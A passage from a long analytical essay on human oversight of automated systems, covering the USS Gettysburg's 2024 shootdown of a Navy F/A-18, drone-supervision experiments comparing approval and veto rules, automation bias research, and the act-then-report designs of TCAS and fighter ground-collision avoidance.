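Some of the faults were in the software. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described them in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay that appeared on Station HYPO by February 2025, about nine months before the report. According to Eyer, the part of Aegis that handles identification reached the ship with faults that nobody had told the crew about. IFF replies, Link 16 position reports from friendly aircraft, and reports from the electronic warfare operators tended to get stuck in it. Eyer added that a separate network, which combines radar data from several ships and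 aircraft and would have identified the jet independently, was down that night.

The essay is commentary based on what people with partial knowledge told Eyer, so its details deserve less weight than the investigation's. But the Navy later supported its main point. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failure contributed is hard to reconcile with all this, or with the IFF and radar malfunctions listed in the same article.

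The helicopter landing reduced the Gettysburg's radar coverage, because a cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar when a helicopter lands to avoid harming the aircraft. Coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired. The Hawkeye overhead was having trouble with its own radar. In Eyer's account, one of the cruiser's operators had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone labeled it a "vampire," the Navy's word for an incoming missile.

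The public accounts don't name the mode Aegis was in, but the investigation treats the shots as Hodges's decision. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before every missile launch and refuses to fire at a track that gives a valid military reply, which in effect gives the computer a veto over the crew. That night the safeguard depended on the same faulty IFF that had misled the crew.

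### Warnings that nobody pressed

Several people knew enough to stop the engagement. Eyer wrote that an operator on the Gettysburg had recognized the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be noticed over the noise. According to TWZ's account of the investigation, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

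The Navy expects sailors to practice "forceful backup," which means speaking up about a suspected mistake until someone deals with it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings, lists the lack of forceful backup on the cruiser as a cause, along with poor cohesion across the group and too little training together. On the Vincennes, the petty officer who mistakenly reported that the airliner was diving repeated himself at every pause. A captain with a minute to decide will mostly hear whoever is most insistent, and the people on the Gettysburg who had the right answer were not insistent enough.

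The investigation put most of the blame on Hodges. It found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that he had low situational awareness, which his team could not help him regain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigation also found fault up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on what the ship's systems displayed.

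### Almost five minutes without an order

Both the admiral commanding the strike group and the battle watch captain, who follows the fight on the admiral's behalf, could have overruled the Gettysburg. The investigation found that the battle watch captain "did not negate" the engagement. For almost five minutes after the first report of it, this officer did not order the cruiser to break off, hold fire or cease fire. The two launches were about 40 seconds apart, which was the time available to prevent the second.

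| Time | What happened | What an order could still have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg announces the engagement and fires at the first jet | Perhaps the hit, if the crew could stop the missile in flight |
| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires at the second jet | The second launch, up to this moment |
| 23:25 | The group's lawyer sees friendly symbols where there had been a missile track, and a voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us" | Perhaps a hit on the second jet, and any shot at the third |
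| Nearly 23:30 | The period without an order ends | Only a further launch |

The staff had almost no chance to save the first jet. The cruiser had detected it only a minute before firing, and announced the engagement at about the time it fired. In practice, command by negation had become act-then-report authority. The call "Stop shooting at us" probably came too late to prevent the second launch as well. To stop that launch, someone on the staff would have had to recognize the mistake from the first report alone and get an order to the cruiser's combat center within 40 seconds.

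That is little time to investigate a track, but it is enough to say "hold fire" if the person listening already knows that friendly aircraft are on approach. The carrier's controllers knew because the first jet had checked in with them. The authority to act on that information was also aboard the carrier, but apparently with different people.

Accounts of the report differ on whether the group could have stopped the shots. Air Force Times concluded that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to avert it. But the investigation, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), found that people across the strike group had the information and time to prevent it, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Both accounts can be true if people lower down knew the jets were friendly and the commanders did not.

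The rest of the five minutes is harder to excuse. After the radio call, the staff had direct evidence that the cruiser was shooting at Americans, and a third Super Hornet was in danger. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet," for suspected friendly fire. Word of the mistake spread through the staff, but no order followed. The five-minute delay did no further damage because the cruiser did not fire at the third jet, though the public accounts don't explain why it didn't.

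Eyer had asked about this silence before the investigation came out. He wrote that the admiral or the battle watch captain could have ended the engagement "with a word," but he did not explain why neither had. The released report explains it only in general terms, citing poor communication and informality between the staff and the warfare commanders. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous, a standard under which the staff should have intervened.

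They may have stayed silent because the Gettysburg, like the Vincennes in 1988, was the ship they would normally have asked about an unidentified track. An officer who stops such a ship from firing during a missile attack also risks letting a real missile hit the carrier, so waiting for certainty would feel safer than saying no. The released findings do not confirm that the battle watch captain reasoned this way.

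Shukla argued that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the battle clearly. He thought the strike group should have imposed tighter control, given the known faults in IFF and the data links. The staff did not know about that night's IFF failures, because the cruiser had not reported them. But the equipment had been failing for weeks, and Air Force Times reported that the strike group had left the problem largely unaddressed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

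Requiring the staff to approve every shot would also have been dangerous. They took almost five minutes to stop a shot, and if they had taken as long to approve one, a missile flying at 290 meters a second would have covered more than 80 kilometers before they answered. The delay is therefore evidence that the staff were not ready, whether their job was to approve shots or to stop them.

### What the Navy changed

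By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies identified since the shootdown. These included software faults found by other ships, as over 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. Officials said they had worked with contractors to fix the IFF software but were still reducing the wider backlog. The Navy also began 15 initiatives in combat training for surface ships. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

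These measures address the false picture on the Gettysburg's screens and the crew's failure to question it. The Navy has disclosed much less about any response to the staff's silence. Shukla wrote that missile defense procedures became more restrictive and flying fell sharply after the incident, but did not describe the procedural changes. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders can't tell whether a battle watch captain now has clearer instructions about when to say no. A senior official admitted to reporters that the Navy could not be fully confident it had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

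Hodges gave up command on January 30, 2025, and accounts differ on whether this was a punishment. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) says Captain John Lucas "relieved" him, a word the Navy also uses for routine handovers. The announcement praises the crew and does not mention the shootdown. According to The Washington Times, Hodges left after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer believed the Navy had not fired Hodges but that Hodges's career was over. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" against those involved and declined to give details.

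An account of the ejection appeared on social media before the report came out. Investigators attributed the disclosure to the aviators' frustration that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or holding anyone responsible. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda bombed it in 2000, argued that the public and Congress need to see such investigations, including who was held accountable and whether money for training and maintenance had run short.

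### Two shootdowns by pilots in 2026

A captain chose to fire at the jets in the Red Sea, so the case is weak evidence against automatic weapons. In each of two incidents during the American war with Iran in 2026, a pilot reportedly fired, which makes it even harder to blame automation for this kind of error.

In March, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. On December 4, an F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in and near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command first explained the loss publicly on December 6, when its preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

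Before that statement, *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16. Their other theory, an Iranian missile, does not fit Central Command's later assessment. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it is also unclear whether anything hit the aircraft. The pilot might have ejected from an undamaged jet to escape an incoming missile, as the crew of the second Super Hornet nearly did in 2024. The Navy's investigators judged that the crew would have been justified in ejecting.

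If the reports are right, a person decided on each shot, so a rule requiring that would not have prevented these losses. The pilot over Hormuz faced conditions much like those on the Gettysburg, with real drones and missiles in the air and friendly jets among them. Central Command was still conducting its full investigation on December 6, and it did not explain in its statement what the other aircraft's crew had seen or whether anyone else could have called off the attack.

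## Experiments comparing approval with veto

The crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries each faced their decision once, so nobody knows how they would have done under different rules. In an experiment, people can do the same task under both approval and a veto. Researchers have mostly used simulated drones, because the US military wanted to fly more drones with fewer operators. Their results don't consistently favor either arrangement. Approval did better in an early study, a veto scored higher in a later one, and the most direct comparison found no difference.

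### One person and several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published the best-known early comparison in 2002. One person controlled up to four simulated vehicles and searched for targets, either by hand, with automation that needed approval, or with automation that acted unless the person objected. The researchers also varied the automation's reliability. Operators performed clearly better with approval than with either alternative, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues' summary in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016). A review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), adds that operators working under approval also trusted the system most and had the best awareness of the situation.

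Accounts of a 2004 follow-up by Ruff's group differ. The 2007 review counts it as a second result favoring approval, but Cummings and Mitchell, who both also worked on that review, say in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it found no difference. The evidence for approval from these studies therefore comes mainly from the first one.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment at MIT, 12 students, officer cadets and active-duty military personnel each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defenses. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline with computer recommendations. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons after giving them up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as new threats, and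 one with 13.

The veto group had the best results on several measures, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention, according to the full report, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with recommendations, which came last, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

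The low score of the group with recommendations is weak evidence that veto works better than approval. That group was not really working under approval, since the computer suggested changes to the schedule but the operators still armed and fired by hand. The suggestions also led operators to neglect drones that needed them at that moment. The display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and operators kept asking to postpone strikes to smooth them out. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee blamed the design of the display, which they went on to change.

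The experiment also measured how often people attacked the wrong target. Occasionally a chat message, with an alert sound, removed a target from the list. Each person nominally had three chances to attack a removed target in the busy session and two in the quiet one, or about 36 and 24 in total. Participants destroyed seven removed targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. The difference between the sessions was statistically significant, but the differences between the four groups were not. Chance alone would produce group differences at least that large about 88 percent of the time.

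Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless suspected the veto group of automation bias, accepting a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it. They warned that a veto might not be suitable for releasing weapons. The warning may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The people working from a table of times also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, even without automatic firing to rely on. They had presumably missed or forgotten the message, and members of the veto group may have done the same.

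### The same task under both rules

Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, compared the two arrangements more directly. The participants were 24 university students, eight each from flight training, air traffic control and human factors, and every student worked under both arrangements. A simulated drone flew a fixed route and sent back 15 pictures of ground vehicles. Software marked suspected threats and was right 80 percent of the time. Under approval, the student had to accept or reject every picture. Under veto, the software processed a picture automatically after 15 seconds unless the student intervened, and a hold button restarted the countdown.

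The students got 95.5 percent of the pictures right under approval and 95.6 percent under the veto. Their ratings of workload and awareness didn't differ significantly either. Based on Reynolds's figures, the true difference in accuracy is unlikely to be more than about two percentage points in either direction.

However, the students usually responded to a picture in under four seconds, and none let the 15-second timer run out more than once. They were in effect approving or rejecting every picture under both rules.

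A little algebra shows why that matters. Suppose a supervisor fails to respond in time to a share m of the machine's proposals, and lets through a share a of the wrong ones when they do respond. The share of wrong proposals that go ahead is

under approval: (1 − m)a

under a veto: m + (1 − m)a

The difference is exactly m, so a supervisor who always responds in time will make the same mistakes under either rule, as long as a stays the same. In Reynolds's experiment, m was at most one picture in 15. The software was wrong on about a fifth of them, so the timer could have raised the error rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, too small an increase for an experiment of that size to detect.

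Under the same formulas, a veto could do worse in real use if supervisors miss more proposals, which raises m, or check less carefully because they expect the machine to act anyway, which raises a. Results from an attentive student with a long deadline are weak evidence about either. Approval has a drawback too, since it blocks correct proposals that nobody answers in time.

An earlier study, *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload* (Wasson, 2005), used the same simulator and varied both the rule and the number of drones per person. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) describes the same design in almost the same words. Reynolds reports Wasson's results for a matching mission, in which the software was again right 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was 89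 percent under approval and 88 percent under the veto.

Wasson's participants were slower under the veto, however, averaging 6.0 seconds per picture compared with 4.6 under approval. Reynolds attributes this to some participants leaving pictures to the software, which waited the full 15 seconds before acting. If the other pictures took an average of 4.6 seconds, about 13 percent must have been left to the software. So a veto saves time only if the window is shorter than the time a person would need to approve. The prize for the best performer was $20 in Wasson's study and $100 in Reynolds's, which may be one reason Reynolds's students so rarely let the timer run out.

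| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | One operator with up to four vehicles | Manual control, approval and veto | Approval did best |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, with four drones each | Three kinds of decision aid, and a veto of up to 30 seconds | Veto beat the recommendations in the busy session; no significant difference in wrong targets |
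| Wasson | Varying numbers of drones per operator | Approval and a 15-second veto | 89% and 88% accuracy; 4.6 s and 6.0 s per picture |
| Reynolds | 24 students | Approval and a 15-second veto | 95.5% and 95.6% accuracy; 3.5 s and 3.7 s per picture |

### Approval without checking

Requiring a person to approve an action does not ensure that they have thought about it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents in which the cockpit automation needed the pilot's consent before carrying out instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction itself had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction wrongly.

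The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the automation was carrying out a sound instruction wrongly. To catch that kind of mistake, a pilot has to understand the instruction and also work out what the automation will do with it. The experiment had no veto condition, so it can't show whether a veto would have been better or worse. It does show that professionals can approve an action they would have rejected if they had understood it.

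Reynolds also cites an earlier study in which airline pilots generally preferred approval, but preferred a veto when the workload was high, the task was complicated or time was short. So they wanted to hand over the decision in roughly the conditions when it would have been hardest for them to check.

The 2007 review describes a similar problem in Dunlap and colleagues' simulation of combat drones in groups of four, six and eight. The drones proposed a plan, and the operator could accept it, reject it or suggest another. Operators got into the habit of accepting the "usually correct proposals," and so attacked more things that were not targets. The review also cites the Patriot shootdowns as cases of operators failing to use a veto. That description fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because a crew chose to fire at the Tornado.

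One compromise is to require approval for the riskier actions and allow a veto for the rest, but mixing the two may slow people down. In US Air Force experiments described in Ruff and Calhoun's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), people assigned tasks to drones and then planned new routes for them. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attributed the difference to mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the automation is set to do. The tactical director near Karbala made an error of this kind. The experiments didn't compare exactly approval and veto, but a system that switches between them would probably have the same problem unless it made very obvious which one applied.

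### Attention, over-reliance and defaults

Three well-studied tendencies help explain why supervisors miss mistakes. The first is that attention fades. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines toward the end of a watch. In experiments published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and were supposed to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

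Most of the decline came after the first 30 minutes, but sessions in the MIT experiment lasted no longer than that. Comparing approval with veto in such short sessions may therefore miss the problem that matters most on a warship, where a watch lasts for hours.

Even within half an hour, operators in the MIT experiment lost track of which drones needed them. Mitchell and colleagues found that this accounted for 63 percent of the time drones spent waiting for attention in the quiet session and 72 percent in the busy one. Much less of the waiting came from drones queuing while the operator was busy with another. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* used a simulation to estimate how this lost awareness affects the number of drones one person can handle. Even under a veto, which should leave the operator with little to do, it cut that number by 36 percent.

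The second tendency is to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 with 24 people using a flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engines for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults the system missed, while those with varying reliability caught about 82 percent. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people had little trouble catching the faults.

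This finding makes a veto harder to design, because a more consistent machine makes fewer mistakes but people are less likely to catch those that remain. The result also suggests that over-reliance depends on how much else the supervisor has to do.

In one of the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer to plan routes with high automation because they knew the aid was imperfect and stopped to verify its suggestions. A designer would want supervisors to do this, but the checking uses up the time that the automation was supposed to save.

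The third tendency is to accept whatever happens by default. In 2003 Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed. Nobody was in a hurry, and changing the answer took one click. A veto makes the machine's action the default, so more of its proposals would probably go through than under approval, even if the supervisor reads every one.

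Reynolds's students are a counterexample, since they almost never left a picture to the default. Processing pictures was their main job, and they could win a prize. People may be more likely to accept the default when vetoing interrupts something else. The students could also usually see whether the software had marked the right vehicle, whereas the organ donation question had no right answer.

### How long people take to respond

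Driving research has the most data on how quickly people take over from automation when they need to. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments on how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they heard or felt an alarm, and when they had practiced taking over. They were slower when holding a phone or looking at something else.

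These figures are averages for groups of drivers, and individual responses vary more. A driver also knows that the alarm means "take the wheel," whereas a supervisor with a veto first has to decide whether anything is wrong. Reynolds's results are closer to that situation:

| What the student had to do | Average under approval (standard deviation) | Average under veto (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
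| Judge a picture and accept or correct it | 3.5 s (1.0) | 3.7 s (1.1) |
| Notice an intruding aircraft and type a known code | 7.5 s (4.4) | 6.9 s (3.2) |
| Notice a warning light and copy out a string of numbers | 8.4 s (2.3) | 8.1 s (2.0) |

The last two tasks include typing, so their times overstate how long it takes to press a veto button. But the students knew these events would occur and were looking at the right screen. The intruder was also easy to notice because it was a bright red aircraft that appeared suddenly on the map.

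The spread matters at least as much as the average. The standard deviations here describe differences between students' average times. If those averages followed a bell curve, one student in 20 would take more than about 12 seconds on average to deal with an intruder under the veto. Times like these usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the slowest student might well take even longer. A window equal to the average response time would be too short for a large share of responses. The crew had about seven seconds to respond to the fast sea-skimming missile, and many of these students, though young and alert, would have been too late.

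### AI agents and recommendations

Few published experiments compare approval with veto for people supervising the same AI agent. One of the closer ones is *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, in which 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

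Taking part in execution helped when the plan was good, but people readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. This resembles Olson and Sarter's finding that pilots approved actions whose consequences they hadn't understood. It suggests that asking people to approve a well-written plan may not expose its errors. The study compared more involvement with less and did not test a timed veto. The agents of 2026 are also considerably more capable than those in the study. If people react to them as Parasuraman's participants reacted to a consistent machine, they will check less as errors become rarer.

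### Students and trained crews

Participants in most of the drone experiments had little training. Those at MIT practiced for 90 to 120 minutes, and Reynolds's students had an instruction session and five minutes of hands-on practice. A ship's combat team trains for months, though Hawley's observations of Patriot crews suggest that long training can still leave people unprepared to question a machine.

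Experts might not do much better. Reynolds's flight students got 97.5 percent of the pictures right, the human factors students 98 percent and the air traffic control students 91 percent, and these differences were not statistically significant. The task needed little knowledge of flying, so it was a poor test of expertise. But Olson and Sarter's airline pilots had plenty of relevant knowledge and still missed conflicts.

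Porat and colleagues worked with five military drone operators, each with four to seven years' experience. They needed about five minutes to check one drone's health with a paper checklist, so checking five would have taken 25 minutes. With moderate automation and better displays, one operator could monitor up to 15 drones but direct the missions of only three. For experts too, the number of machines one person can supervise depends on how much judgment each machine requires.

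In some ways the simulators made it too easy to stay alert. Reynolds's software was wrong one time in five, which constantly reminded the students to check it. Several said the prize money kept them attentive to a boring task. By contrast, a Patriot crew in 2003 could go for weeks without seeing a real missile or a false alarm.

The stakes also pushed Reynolds's students and the crew of the Gettysburg in different directions. Some of the students said they would not risk marking a friendly vehicle as a threat even when they had little doubt. Missing a threat in the simulator put them in no danger, but the Gettysburg's crew believed they could lose the ship if they waited.

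Small experiments also can't measure rare mistakes. The busy session at MIT gave 12 people a total of about 36 opportunities to attack a wrong target. A crew that made this mistake once in every 100 opportunities would have about a 70 percent chance of making none in 36, so an experiment of that size would usually fail to distinguish it from a crew that never made the mistake.

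## Aircraft that act first and report to controllers afterwards

Airline pilots normally need an air traffic controller's permission to change altitude. But if their collision-avoidance equipment signals a climb or a descent, they follow the instruction at once and tell the controller afterwards. Airlines have worked under this act-then-report authority since the 1990s. In some American fighters, a computer goes further and takes the controls from the pilot for a few seconds to keep the jet from hitting the ground.

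### What a pilot may do without permission

Pilots must normally keep to their clearance, which is a controller's permission to fly a certain route or altitude. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows an American pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action to break any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency." A cabin fire would justify descending immediately through other aircraft's altitudes, but not ignoring the controller for the rest of the flight.

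eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* gives a separate exception for TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. A pilot who obeys a TCAS order to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory, doesn't first have to decide whether the situation counts as an emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had allowed this as a policy while airlines tested and installed the equipment. It wrote the exception into law with *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995).

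In return, the pilot must notify the controller of the deviation as soon as possible. After using emergency authority, the pilot must also obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). The controller hears about the maneuver by radio too late to prevent it, but in time to move other aircraft out of the way. If the pilot broke a rule, a written report is required only if the FAA later asks for one, and it lets the FAA judge whether the pilot was right.

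### How TCAS arranges opposite maneuvers

TCAS works independently of the controller and of radar on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and works out their distance from how long the reply takes. According to FAA slides from 2024, it watches out to about 14 nautical miles and handles up to 30 aircraft. From successive replies, it estimates the time left before the closest approach:

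τ = r/c

where r is the distance between the aircraft and c is the speed at which they are closing. Two jets meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a nautical mile every four seconds. At cruising altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when τ falls to about 48 seconds, which in this case is 12 miles. The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they shouldn't maneuver yet. At about 35 seconds, or just under 9 miles, TCAS issues a resolution advisory if the aircraft are also likely to pass too close in altitude.

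The computer chooses a direction by estimating how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each produce. If both aircraft have TCAS and one computer chooses a climb first, it sends the other a message ruling out a climb, and the other selects a descent. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes.

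The pilots hear "climb, climb" and see the required vertical speed on a display. TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will react within about five seconds and pull up gently until they are climbing at about 1,500 feet a minute. It keeps recalculating and can strengthen or reverse the order. When the danger has passed, it announces "clear of conflict," and the pilots return to their clearance.

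The two maneuvers TCAS orders are safe as a pair, so a controller who changes one can steer the aircraft back toward each other. Controllers usually can't see what TCAS has ordered, their radar picture refreshes only every few seconds, and speaking an instruction takes several more. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation makes any crew that doesn't respond to an advisory responsible for safe separation. It also warns that crews may respond late because they fear FAA scrutiny. A duty to report can therefore make pilots slower to act if they expect to be punished for acting.

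### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet over the German town of Überlingen. Everyone on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. Both aircraft had working TCAS, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and TCAS data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

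| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot starts down two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot has just started down | |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Acknowledges the controller | Repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending | |
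| 21:35:19 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | Descending | |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet, and either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing obeyed its first TCAS order, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the gap would have been about 1,100 feet. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

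The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending on the controller's instruction when TCAS ordered them to climb. Three seconds later, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction to descend a few seconds after the TCAS order. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

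The Boeing's crew followed TCAS almost immediately but didn't tell the controller for another 23 seconds. The copilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first warning, which may have contributed to the delay. By the time the crew reported, the controller had already repeated the order to the Tupolev, and 13 seconds remained before the collision. Pilots are right to fly the maneuver before they report it, so it is normal for the controller not to know about it in the first seconds. This is safe only if every crew already knows whether to follow TCAS or the controller when they conflict.

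The crews didn't have that certainty in 2002. The BFU found the international, national and company rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory." The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an addition. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

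Seventeen months earlier, in January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. The last-second dive injured about 100 people.

### How the rule changed

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not maneuver in the opposite direction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or of approaching ground still take precedence over TCAS. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The first report therefore briefly suspends the controller's authority over that aircraft.

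Engineers also changed the software. During the Überlingen descent, TCAS kept telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, although both were descending. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a revision to the logic for reversing advisories, proposed in 2004 after European researchers found weaknesses in cases where one aircraft doesn't follow its advisory. The revision became part of Version 7.1. According to the FAA, that version also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off." The old wording left pilots to work out which way to adjust.

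Some airliners now fly the TCAS maneuver automatically, which also removes the delay of the pilot's reaction. Airbus developed the autopilot mode that does this, first certified on the A380 in 2009. The pilots can veto the maneuver at any moment by disconnecting the autopilot and taking over, and the controller still hears about it afterwards.

TCAS also gives no climb or descent orders very close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal and false alarms would be common. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS had warned of traffic, but the plane was too low for the system to order a maneuver.

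### Fighters that avoid the ground by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixed on a target or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it begins a recovery the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The computer rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the jet is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

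Asking the pilot first would not work when the pilot may be unconscious. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn is unconscious for an average of 12 seconds and needs 15 more to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 177 m of height every second, or nearly 4.8 km in those 27 seconds.

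A warning followed by a veto window would work for an unconscious pilot, since silence would let the recovery go ahead, but it would have to start much earlier. At constant speed, the height lost in pulling out of a dive is

h = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in g. For the same dive and a 5 g pull, h is about 450 m. Allowing one second to roll upright adds 177 m, so the computer can wait until the jet is about 630 m above flat ground, some three and a half seconds from impact. A five-second veto window would move the starting point up to about 1,500 m. Pilots deliberately dive below that height when they attack ground targets, so they would get many warnings they didn't need. These figures leave out any safety margin, but they show why the designers preferred a very late recovery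 to an earlier one that the pilot could forbid.

### Twelve F-16s, and at least three F-22s

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on December 2. That count covers only F-16s and may be out of date. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the Air Force Safety Center had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s in 2022. Together, the figures come to at least 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

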